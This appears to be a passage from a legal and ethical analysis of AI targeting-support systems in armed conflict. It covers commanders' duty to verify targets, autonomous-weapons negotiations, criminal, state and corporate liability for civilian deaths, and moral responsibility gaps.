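Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law, and it binds even states that never joined Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel, which have not joined, both accept distinction and proportionality as custom. In its 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC concluded that these rules and the main precautions apply in all armed conflicts, including those against armed groups, whereas the Protocol mainly covers wars between states.

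States disagree more about the rule on doubt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law included a presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain joined the Protocol but declared that the rule applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops.

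Türkiye, which has not joined, made a more general reservation during UN talks on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, its delegate accepted the draft text on the understanding that each state would apply it only to the extent of its existing obligations. She added that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as settled custom.

### Who plans and who decides

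Article 57 places the first three precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland entered a reservation limiting these words to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but later withdrew it. Without such a limit, the ordinary meaning covers the commander who approves a strike and the staff who prepare it for approval.

Article 57 does not clearly cover a developer who trained a model two years before an attack and did not plan the attack itself. The duty of constant care still binds the armed force, which must get from its developers the information its planners will need, such as error rates for the population in question and the age of the data. But an engineer who lowers the threshold because commanders want 200 more names for the next day is helping to plan the next day's attacks. The same is arguably true of the Israeli source who said he had added about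 1,200 people to the tracking systems on his own initiative.

An analyst who nominates a target takes part in planning the attack, even if several superiors must still approve the target. The analyst must check the recommendation against any other evidence that can feasibly be obtained, and report doubts as well as conclusions. In the invented case, the analyst should have told the commander that the list of calls came from the same records as the score and that he had consulted no other source.

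Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser gives an opinion on an attack but does not approve it. The opinion protects nobody if it is based on wrong facts, as at Minab, so a careful adviser would ask how the staff know what a building is and when someone last checked.

The commander can divide the checks before an attack among his staff but remains bound by the duty himself. He usually has the best overview of what the attack is meant to achieve, so he is also the one who must weigh that advantage against the expected harm.

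The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies to planners and commanders, and also to others, such as a pilot who sees children in the yard. Britain accepts this duty only for those who have the authority and the practical possibility to call off the attack.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the systems reportedly used in Gaza help to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. When a program selects a target, the better reading of the law is that an officer who adopts the recommendation as the basis for an attack has planned that attack and must verify the target. If nobody counted as having planned the attack because an officer merely passed on the program's selection, an armed force could escape part of Article 57 by automating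 its staff work. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, supports this reading by stating that IHL places obligations on states and people, not machines.

### When a commander may rely on a recommendation

No commander can personally check every fact in a file, and commanders have always relied on scouts, informants and staff. Lawyers judge a commander's decision against what a "reasonable commander" would have concluded, meaning a competent commander acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time.

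This standard excuses some mistakes. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic over the devastation of northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, and the tribunal accepted that the situation could honestly have looked that way to him. But good faith is not always enough. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based the test for proportionality on a "reasonably well-informed person" who makes reasonable use of the available information. Under this test, a commander who leaves a warning unread cannot defend himself by saying he did not know what it said.

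The duty to verify extends to what is feasible, which Britain defines as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A headquarters planning next week's attacks can do checks that a platoon under fire cannot. Software can also make more checks feasible. If software can search for schools around a target in thirty seconds, a commander has less excuse for skipping the search than if someone had to look through paper maps.

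It is less clear what counts as "reasonably available" in a large organisation. At Minab, the commander may have had no practical way to find the analyst's 2019 note in a separate system, but the US military had separated the systems and could have connected them. Each individual might therefore have acted reasonably while the state failed in its duty. The UN mission's finding on verification was about the United States rather than any individual officer.

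No treaty specifies when a program's recommendation is good enough. A reasonable commander would want to know how often the program had been right about a similar population, how old its data was, and whether anyone had compared the result with a separate source. If the answers were good, he could give the recommendation as much weight as a report from a reliable informant, and perhaps more, because informants' error rates are rarely measured. Without those answers, he can learn little from a high score. A commander who ignores a well-tested program's finding that a building is full of people, because he distrusts computers, also fails to make reasonable use of the information he has.

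A practice can be common and still be unreasonable. Even if everyone in a unit relied on the 20-second check that some Israeli officers have described, it could not verify what Article 57 requires.

### A 71% score and two minutes to decide

Suppose a commander receives a recommendation to attack a man standing beside a parked van. The screen shows a confidence score of 71%, and tests in this city have confirmed that about 71% of recommendations with that score are correct. The van will leave in two minutes. A drone is filming the street, but the commander has not looked at the video.

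The person ordering the attack has to watch the video first, because it is available, he has time to watch it, and it could change his mind. If he doesn't, he breaches the duty to verify, even if the man targeted is a fighter.

The program has not used the video, so the commander can treat it as separate evidence and multiply the starting odds of about 2.4 to 1 by the ratio in the middle column. These ratios are invented.

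| What the video shows | How likely this is for a fighter, compared with a civilian | Chance that he is a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| He is carrying an automatic rifle | 20 times as likely | 98% |
| He is standing by the van | Equally likely | 71% |
| He is unloading groceries with two children | A quarter as likely | 38% |

If the man is only standing there, the commander has done everything feasible and still does not know whether the man is a lawful target. The law requires only feasible checks, so the commander does not have to make more, but this does not make the man a lawful target, and the separate rule on doubt still applies.

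The Protocol does not define how much doubt is enough. A commander who attacked a hundred people at these odds would expect 29 of them to be civilians, and that seems to be substantial doubt even by the British standard. The commander should let the van go or have the drone follow it until he knows more.

The decision would be harder if other intelligence suggested that the van was carrying a bomb to a crowded checkpoint. Many military lawyers would then accept less certainty, because waiting could also lead to deaths. Others apply Article 50 as written and would still treat the man as a civilian while real doubt remained.

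The reason for the time limit also matters. Here the commander has two minutes because the van is leaving, which he can't control. If the limit came from a daily quota or a long queue of files, his own headquarters would have created the pressure and could remove it.

Even the man with the rifle may have people around him, and the 98% applies only to his status. The commander still has to estimate how many people the attack would harm and consider a smaller weapon or a quieter street. If a bus pulls up and the expected harm becomes excessive, the commander must call off the strike.

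### Dorsey's objection to numbers

To judge proportionality, commanders must compare civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches law at Utrecht University, argues in a policy note for HCSS that this comparison depends on human reasoning in language about the particular situation, and that armed forces have increasingly replaced such reasoning with figures. Her examples include casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations, risk matrices and the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths an officer may accept before needing a superior's approval.

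According to Dorsey, AI did not start this trend, but it produces more figures, faster, and makes them look more precise than they are. Commanders may then treat the output as the answer, which could lead to a decision that the law prohibits even though the algorithm appears to justify it.

Suppose that two attacks would each kill 15 civilians. One would stop a crew that is firing rockets at a town, and the other would kill a junior fighter asleep at home. If the cut-off value for both is 20, an officer could approve either without consulting anyone. The cut-off is an internal rule about who must approve an attack, but an officer whose estimate falls below it may think the attack is also lawful. American forces used such values for years and had dropped them from their doctrine by 2018. Israeli officers have reported similar limits in Gaza.

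A single estimate can also leave out what a commander needs to know to take precautions. Suppose the software predicts four civilian deaths for each of two buildings. The first always has four cleaners inside. The second is a hall that is empty nine days out of ten and holds 40 people on the tenth, for an average of four. Checking the hall just before the attack could prevent all the harm there, but a commander who sees only the average won't know to send anyone.

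One reply is that IHL regulates an attack's expected effects and the care people take, and leaves the choice of tools to them. Article 57 does not prohibit a commander from using an estimate. Russia took a similar position on autonomous weapons at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

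The reply's account of the text of the law is correct. Numbers can also improve a decision. "Fifteen deaths" is easier for a superior or a court to examine than "low collateral damage", and a commander who has no estimate may imagine a smaller number. Dorsey accepts that decision-support systems can help to prevent violations, but she objects that commanders may stop judging for themselves once they have a figure. A commander who does so has not taken the care that the law requires, even by the reply's own account.

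Whether commanders do this is an empirical question, but most of the experiments described earlier tested how people identify targets. In the exception, cadets changed their minds about sacrificing civilians, in both directions, on an adviser's recommendation. This suggests that an estimate could sway commanders, but not that it would make them accept more civilian deaths rather than fewer.

### Reviewing software before its first use

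Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile clearly needs such a review. Whether software that only recommends targets needs one depends on what "means or method" covers, and the Protocol does not define either word.

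The narrower reading appears in a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare from a Harvard research programme, which defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems and platforms that forces use to attack. A program that sorts phone records does not easily fit that definition. If it did, states might also have to review maps and radios. Klaudia Klonowska argues for the broader reading in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, a paper that Dorsey cites. The case for that reading is good when software shapes how an army fights. Choosing people by their resemblance to known fighters and bombing them at home is plausibly a method of warfare, even though the program fires nothing.

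Some states' objections go beyond the inclusion of software in legal reviews. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policies. Türkiye told the UN experts that it would carry out the legal reviews in their text only in accordance with its own obligations.

One review would not be enough for software whose settings change. In the earlier city example, loosening the threshold cut the predictive value from 71% to 27%. Reviewers who had approved the strict threshold would have learned little about the loose one, which an officer could introduce in an afternoon. The UN experts' 2025 draft recommends a new review when a change significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies targets. This would also make sense for decision-support systems. Article 36 may not require it, but commanders can hardly meet their duty to verify targets by relying on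 software whose error rate nobody has measured.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations have focused solely on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, as HCSS points out, so they do not deal with decision-support systems. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans weapons with indiscriminate or excessively harmful effects.

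The UN expert group ended three years of work by adopting a report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and notes that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report characterises autonomous weapons, affirms the need for human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening it, and the final version lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability and explainability.

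The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had already removed a paragraph about manufacturing and related matters. He explained on 3 September that he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). These deletions shift the text's focus from the people who build a weapon towards those who use it.

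Before the adoption, in den Bosch also recorded the group's understanding that whether a system fits its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not on what it was designed for. A Patriot battery would therefore probably count even while its crew was using manual mode. Maven would not count if a person selects the target and orders the strike, as in the Pentagon's demonstrations.

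Decision-support software could still matter in borderline cases under the definition. The text refers to a "specific group of targets", which in den Bosch said means a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If a program proposes twenty lorries as targets, an officer accepts them with one click and an autonomous weapon then attacks them, states could disagree about whether the officer determined the group.

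Stricter rules for autonomous weapons would not necessarily close this gap. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. An outdated target list poses the same danger, but the proposed rules would not cover such a list if a person approved each attack.

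In November, the convention's review conference agreed on two more years of work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so a majority could not overrule the three. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

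### Rules that reach decision-support systems

A separate UN discussion of military AI is broad enough to include software such as Maven and Lavender, but it does not create legal obligations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which invited states to give their views with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Dorsey, Bo and Bode were among the academics who made a submission. States held further exchanges in June 2026.

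The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous systems include weapons with software that points out or ranks possible targets for an operator, so the directive applies to some decision support. But it excludes systems that are not weapons, so a separate platform that only prepares target lists appears to fall outside it, even if a weapon crew acts on the list minutes later.

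The directive is also a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. It allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review of certain autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, but no official can waive the duty under customary law to verify a target.

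## Who can be held liable after civilians are harmed

An officer can break the rules on verifying targets without becoming criminally liable for the deaths that follow. A criminal court has to establish what the officer knew and intended, whereas a civil court decides whether someone owes the victims a remedy. In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) apply this distinction to teams of people and machines. They note that civil liability usually leads to compensation and criminal liability to imprisonment.

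In another invented case, an army's program marks a baker as a fighter because he has changed his phone and address three times since fleeing his district. In tests, 71% of the program's marks were correct. An analyst approves this one after 20 seconds. The commander, who has demanded 100 names a day, orders a strike on the baker's home, knowing that his wife and three children are inside, and the strike kills the whole family. A defence ministry official had put the program into service after reading the test results, and the company that designed the screen had left out the age of the data.

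### What the analyst must have known

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), the prosecution must prove both intent and knowledge to convict someone of a war crime, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge also covers circumstances, such as the fact that the person under attack is a civilian.

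The analyst meant the army to attack the baker, but he believed the baker was a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest that such a case depends on whether relying on the faulty output was a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Statute is more generous to the accused, because it excuses a mistake that removes the required intent or knowledge and does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. Carelessness still matters as evidence, because judges may not believe that someone who clicked past an obvious warning was really mistaken.

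Additional Protocol I uses a wider term, making it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in Galić that "wilfully" includes recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not negligence. A 20-second review is consistent with either. The analyst was reckless if he thought the baker might well be a civilian and approved the strike anyway, but probably only negligent if the possibility never occurred to him.

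The ICC has been stricter. In the cases of Thomas Lubanga and Germain Katanga, two Congolese militia leaders, its judges read "will occur" as requiring near certainty. The UN mission on Iran based its finding about Minab on awareness of a substantial risk, which might not be enough for an ICC conviction.

### When an error rate becomes knowledge

Suppose that the commander had read the test results too. He knew only that there was a 29% risk of a mistake about the baker. But he ordered attacks on all 100 marks on the day's list, and he could expect about 29 of them to be wrong. If the program's errors are independent, the chance that all 100 were correct is 0.71¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 trillion.

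A prosecutor could argue that he therefore knew his order would kill civilians in the ordinary course of events, even though he didn't know which names were wrong. Someone who leaves a bomb in a market also knows that civilians will die without knowing which ones.

The defence can reasonably reply that an army that misidentified only 1% of its targets would have less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 1,000 attacks without a mistake. If the statistical certainty of a mistake were enough for guilt, almost every commander in a long war would be guilty, however careful. The commander also differs from the bomber, who attacks the market itself, because he directs each attack at someone he believes is probably a fighter.

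A known error rate is therefore better evidence that a commander accepted a risk than that he foresaw the harm. Whether accepting the risk was reckless depends on its size and on how easily he could have reduced it. Here the risk was 29%, and he allowed analysts to skip feasible checks, so the case that he was reckless is strong. His defence would be much weaker with the loose threshold from the earlier city example, where only 27% of the marks were correct. A commander who knew that figure, and had no other evidence, could not honestly say he thought each person on the list was probably a fighter.

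His mistake about the baker does not excuse the deaths of the wife and children, whom he expected to kill. The Rome Statute makes it a separate crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. Judges would weigh the four deaths he expected against the advantage of killing the fighter he thought was there.

This charge can apply even when the software is right. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom Israel located by running his intercepted calls through an experimental AI audio tool. The military approved the attack despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings to be sure of killing him. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. A court would have to decide whether the civilian deaths commanders expected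 were clearly excessive.

The Statute includes this crime only for international armed conflicts, which are mainly wars between states. If the baker's family died in a war between a government and rebels, ICC prosecutors could not charge anyone with it.

### Supervising people and supervising software

Article 28 covers commanders who fail to control their forces. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the knowledge that Article 30 requires. For civilian superiors, such as the ministry official, the prosecution must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

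If analysts were approving people they knew to be civilians in order to meet the quota, and the commander would have found out by reading a sample of files, Article 28 would readily apply to him. But if the analysts honestly believed the marks, they committed no crime for which he could be held responsible under Article 28. A program can't commit a crime, so failing to supervise it is not enough by itself to make him liable under that article.

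Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to test and update the software, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and be able to stop it. The commander would discipline the people responsible for an error. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders, because each controls part of the system.

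The proposal addresses what went wrong in the baker's case, where the commander demanded 100 names a day from a program with a known error rate and never looked at how his staff were using it. But Article 28 holds a commander responsible for crimes committed by others, and here there may be no such crime. Without one, a court would have to attribute a crime to the program, which Scharf and Bazzy agree has no intent. Extending the rule to programmers is even harder, since a programmer can't give soldiers orders or punish them. Defence lawyers would also cite Article 22, which forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

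### Strict liability and the Katanga case

Strict liability would remove the need to prove a mental element. Scharf and Bazzy report that Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake argue that taking part in a collective system, such as an AI-assisted military infrastructure, should be enough for criminal responsibility, regardless of individual intent. Williams and Westlake draw on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict members of a group for foreseeable crimes that went beyond their common plan.

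Scharf and Bazzy object that even this doctrine requires the crimes to be foreseeable, so it is not a precedent for liability without fault. The doctrine is also contested. The tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply this form of it to crimes of the 1970s, and the ICC has never used it. Scharf and Bazzy add that war crimes carry moral condemnation, which makes little sense without fault. Strict liability would also require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, at a time when states are reluctant to accept binding rules. Some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

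The best argument for strict liability is that officials have a reason to stay ignorant when liability depends on what they knew. An official who read the test results is easier to convict than one who refused to commission any tests. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal, accessory liability for people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous system, creates the same incentive, although they say it does the reverse. They avoid this problem when they extend liability to people who "should have known", but a negligence standard for accessories is a much larger change to the law than they suggest.

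Scharf and Bazzy's main precedent is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Katanga as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. They compare Katanga, who supplied weapons and support to the attackers, with people who field or use risky software, and call the software a "digital co-perpetrator". But the fighters at Bogoro meant to kill civilians, and Katanga knew it. The judges convicted him under Article 25(3)(d), which requires a group with a common criminal purpose and a contributor who shares its criminal aim or knows what the group intends. Nobody in the baker's case planned to kill someone for being a civilian.

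The comparison works when people do have such a plan. If commanders decided to attack civil defence workers, and an engineer who knew this adjusted the program to find them, prosecutors could charge her as an accessory without needing a legal theory about software.

Strict liability is easier to defend when the consequence is payment instead of prison. Manufacturers in many countries already pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. A state could similarly pass a law to compensate the relatives of every civilian whom its forces wrongly mark as a target and kill. It could do this on its own, so Scharf and Bazzy's worries about treaties would not apply.

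### When the state is responsible but no individual is guilty

International law treats what soldiers do on duty as the conduct of their state, even when they exceed their orders. A claimant has to prove that the army broke a rule, but not which person made the decisive mistake. Approving the baker's name after 20 seconds, when better checks were feasible, breaks the duty to verify targets. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concludes that the United States violated international humanitarian law at Minab by failing to take all feasible precautions, a finding that doesn't depend on any one person's guilt.

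State responsibility still requires a breach. If the army made every feasible check and reasonably concluded that the baker was a fighter, and the other expected deaths were not excessive, it might owe his relatives nothing.

A state that breaks the law must make full reparation, which can include restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying compensation, and acknowledging the wrong. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, already required states to pay compensation for their forces' violations "if the case demands". For the baker's surviving relatives, reparation might mean money for lost support, a public statement that he was a civilian, and the removal of his name from the army's records of fighters. The state may also have to promise changes to prevent a repeat. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) presents learning and reform as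 part of what the law requires after Minab.

But states owe this duty mainly to one another, and national courts have usually refused to let victims of war claim directly under international law, so relatives often depend on their government to bring a claim. Iran sued the United States over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability. If the baker's own government had killed him, there might be no other state willing to bring the case.

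### Suing the company

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, said of Maven that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'*. Commanders remain responsible, but a company can also owe compensation. The International Criminal Court can try a company's executives but not the company itself, so the baker's relatives would have to sue it in national courts.

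In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* limited lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear certain claims by foreigners. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had sued Cisco under the statute, saying it had developed surveillance technology that helped China identify and arrest them. The majority held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute for violations of international law, which also rules out claims for aiding and abetting such violations. A foreign family could therefore no longer use the statute to sue a company for allegedly helping an army commit a war crime.

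Ordinary negligence claims remain possible. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in April 2026, concerned a contractor in Afghanistan whose employee, a Taliban operative, carried out a suicide attack on an American base. A wounded soldier sued the contractor for poor supervision. The justices let the claim go ahead by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct the soldier complained about. They also discussed an older test for defective equipment, under which a supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about.

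For the company that left the age of the data off the screen, much would depend on the contract:

- If the army specified a screen without dates and the company warned it of the danger, the company probably has a defence.
- If the contract said only that the screen must show a ranked list, the defence probably fails, because the company could have added dates without breaking the contract.
- If the contract required dates and the company left them out, the defence fails.

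If the company lost this defence, the relatives would still have to prove that it was negligent and that showing the dates would have changed the decision. The company would reply that a commander ordered the strike, and that a court can't judge the company's screen without judging the commander's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that a claim still fails if the contractor's conduct amounts to the government's own. Congress could also pass a law giving contractors more protection.

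Palantir's new check for flaws in intelligence would be of limited use to a claimant in an American court. Federal rules of evidence generally bar using a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix their products. A claimant could still cite the check to show that it was feasible if Palantir denied this.

### Which court can hear the case

The ICC's jurisdiction normally depends on where a crime took place or on the nationality of the accused. Palestine joined the Court in 2015, so the Court's prosecutors can investigate attacks in Gaza even though Israel is not a member. Jurisdiction is harder to establish for Minab because Iran, the United States and Israel are not parties to the Rome Statute.

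Iran could change this by itself. DAWN, an advocacy group, points out that Article 12(3) lets a non-member accept the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory from a chosen date. Such a declaration could also expose Iranian officials to prosecution for crimes committed there. *The Possibility of Subject-Matter Restriction of Ad Hoc Jurisdiction Acceptance* (2026), an article in an Iranian law journal, discusses whether a state can limit what its declaration covers. In May, Iran requested that two cases about the school be sent to the ICC, according to CCTV+'s *Iran-School Attack/ICC* (2026), which relays Iran's state news agency, but such a request is not a declaration. Even with jurisdiction, the Court would need other countries to arrest any American suspect.

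The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. Iran accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in June 2023 (International Court of Justice, *The Islamic Republic of Iran files a declaration recognizing the compulsory jurisdiction*, 2023), but can rely on that only against states that have also accepted it. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s. To sue it, Iran would have to find a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction, as it did with an aviation treaty in the airliner case.

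Families from Minab have begun civil proceedings in Tehran. *'They never came home'* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported the first hearing on 30 November. A judgment against the United States would be difficult to enforce abroad, because states are normally immune in other countries' courts for what their armed forces do. Suing in American courts would be no easier, because the law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime.

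### The records that would decide the case

Depending on the records, the same 20-second approval could point to the analyst, the commander or the company.

| Record | What it could prove | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the data and software | Whether the data was old and which model produced the mark | The army and the company |
| Score and threshold | How close the baker was to the cut-off and who had set it | The army |
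| Copy of the screen | Whether the analyst saw a warning or a date | The army, if the software saved it |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether anyone consulted another source | The army |
| Reasons for approval | What the analyst and commander believed | The army |
| Test results and complaints | What the official and the company knew about errors | The ministry and the company |

If the screen carried a warning about old data and the analyst dismissed it, he may have been reckless. If it showed only a score, his mistake looks more honest, and the designers have more to explain. If the log shows that he approved 90 names in half an hour, the quota becomes evidence against the commander. No single entry is conclusive, because the analyst might have studied the baker's file the day before, and the reason he typed might be a stock phrase.

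Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, recommends tamper-resistant records of every input and decision, including the options that people rejected. Each stage, from collecting the data to reviewing the attack, would be linked to a named person or team. This would help investigators trace an error years later. Scharf and Bazzy warn that investigators may not be able to reconstruct how a system worked if it has changed since the attack. The army would therefore also have to keep the version used in the attack.

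The relatives may know better than anyone who the baker was, but they have almost none of these records. Secrecy makes this worse. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks on the problems of combining government secrecy with software that is already hard to understand. In *Hencely*, the dissenting justices feared that lawsuits would force the military to disclose sensitive combat records.

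Armed forces also have a reason not to keep detailed logs, because prosecutors could use them to convict military personnel. Courts can partly correct for this in claims against a state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice accepted that a claimant may rely more on inference when the other state controls access to the evidence. But in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove the defendant's guilt, so a court can't convict an analyst just because his army deleted the logs.

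### Missing law and missing enforcement

Carelessness that falls short of a war crime can still be an offence under national military law. In the United States, service members can commit dereliction of duty through neglect alone. An army with a similar rule could charge the analyst with skipping a required check, and perhaps the commander with making that check impossible.

Armed forces do not always use these powers. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification that Scharf and Bazzy attribute to overreliance on data. The Pentagon admitted the mistake but punished nobody. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council in March that the Minab strike must be investigated as a potential war crime, but the Pentagon has not published its own report. Existing law also requires the state to pay for a breach, but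 the victims have no court that can order it to do so.

In other cases, the law doesn't cover the conduct. Under its current reading of Article 30, the ICC can't convict a commander who recklessly accepts a high error rate but isn't nearly certain that civilians will die. It has no charge for causing clearly excessive harm in a civil war, and no form of accessory liability that clearly covers an engineer or official whose carelessness contributes to an honest mistake. ICC members could amend the Statute to cover these cases, but they would have to decide how careless someone must be to deserve prison. Any legislature could give foreign victims a right to claim compensation from the state without settling that question.

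## Who is morally to blame

Someone can deserve blame for a death even if no court could convict them, because moral criticism does not require criminal intent. But philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it, knew or should have known what they were doing, and had a fair chance to act otherwise. Devitt (2022), writing about civilians harmed by teams of people and AI, similarly lists awareness of the situation, the ability to intervene, and freedom to decide. She adds that ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves ignorant.

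### A reviewer with 20 seconds

Suppose the analyst who approved the strike on the baker saw only the program's own data, and that his commander had ordered him to spend no more than 20 seconds on each file to keep pace.

The operator could have saved the baker by pressing a button, so in one sense he had control. But he had no way to tell the baker's file from a fighter's, and he did not know that the baker was a civilian. He did know that he was checking the program only against its own data.

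He could also have asked for more time, told his superiors that the check was worthless, or refused to approve anything. Any of these might have led to a reprimand, a transfer or a trial. A conscript who faces prison has less freedom than an officer who would only lose a promotion. Still, someone who helps decide who will be killed should accept fairly serious consequences rather than go along with a procedure like this one.

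The analyst therefore deserves little blame for missing this mistake, and more for carrying on with a check he knew was meaningless. How much more depends on when he realised this. On his first morning he might have assumed that someone else had verified the names, but after three weeks he could hardly have thought so. At least one officer in Gaza called his own review a mere stamp of approval.

Ethicists often move blame to an earlier choice in this way. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him for getting into the car. Unlike the driver, the analyst worked under conditions that somebody else created.

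### When nobody could predict what the machine would do

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave a responsibility gap. The maker of an ordinary machine knows what it will do and answers for its failures. A machine that keeps learning during use follows rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that nobody controls such a machine enough to deserve blame for what it does.

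Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmer can say that he warned the buyers about its limits, the commander can say that he did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow also held that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone bears responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

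The best objection to the idea of a responsibility gap is that people who release something unpredictable usually know it is unpredictable. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park is to blame for the bite even if he could not foresee whom it would bite. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the gap on related grounds in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that a series of human decisions precedes the use of any such weapon, so a chain of responsibility "is always present".

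Tracing the decisions that led to a death can show who contributed to it without showing that any of those people were at fault. Even if developers tested a system thoroughly, a commander kept it within its limits and analysts checked separate sources, a civilian could still die, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame.

But this can happen without any learning machine, though AI may make it more frequent. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all pointed to enemy fighters in one place. He authorised his men to shoot, and they wounded two other Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. If his account is complete, he took responsibility for a mistake that most people would hardly blame him for.

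Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to software that only recommends, because a person still decides to attack. The strike on the baker was the commander's act, whatever the program had suggested. Developers chose the examples, the program ranked him, the analyst saw nothing that contradicted the ranking, and the commander trusted the analyst's check. The people involved all relied on the judgment that the baker was a fighter, but perhaps no person had made it. People can foresee this failure and prevent it by making someone responsible for that judgment, which is a reason to criticise whoever designed the procedure.

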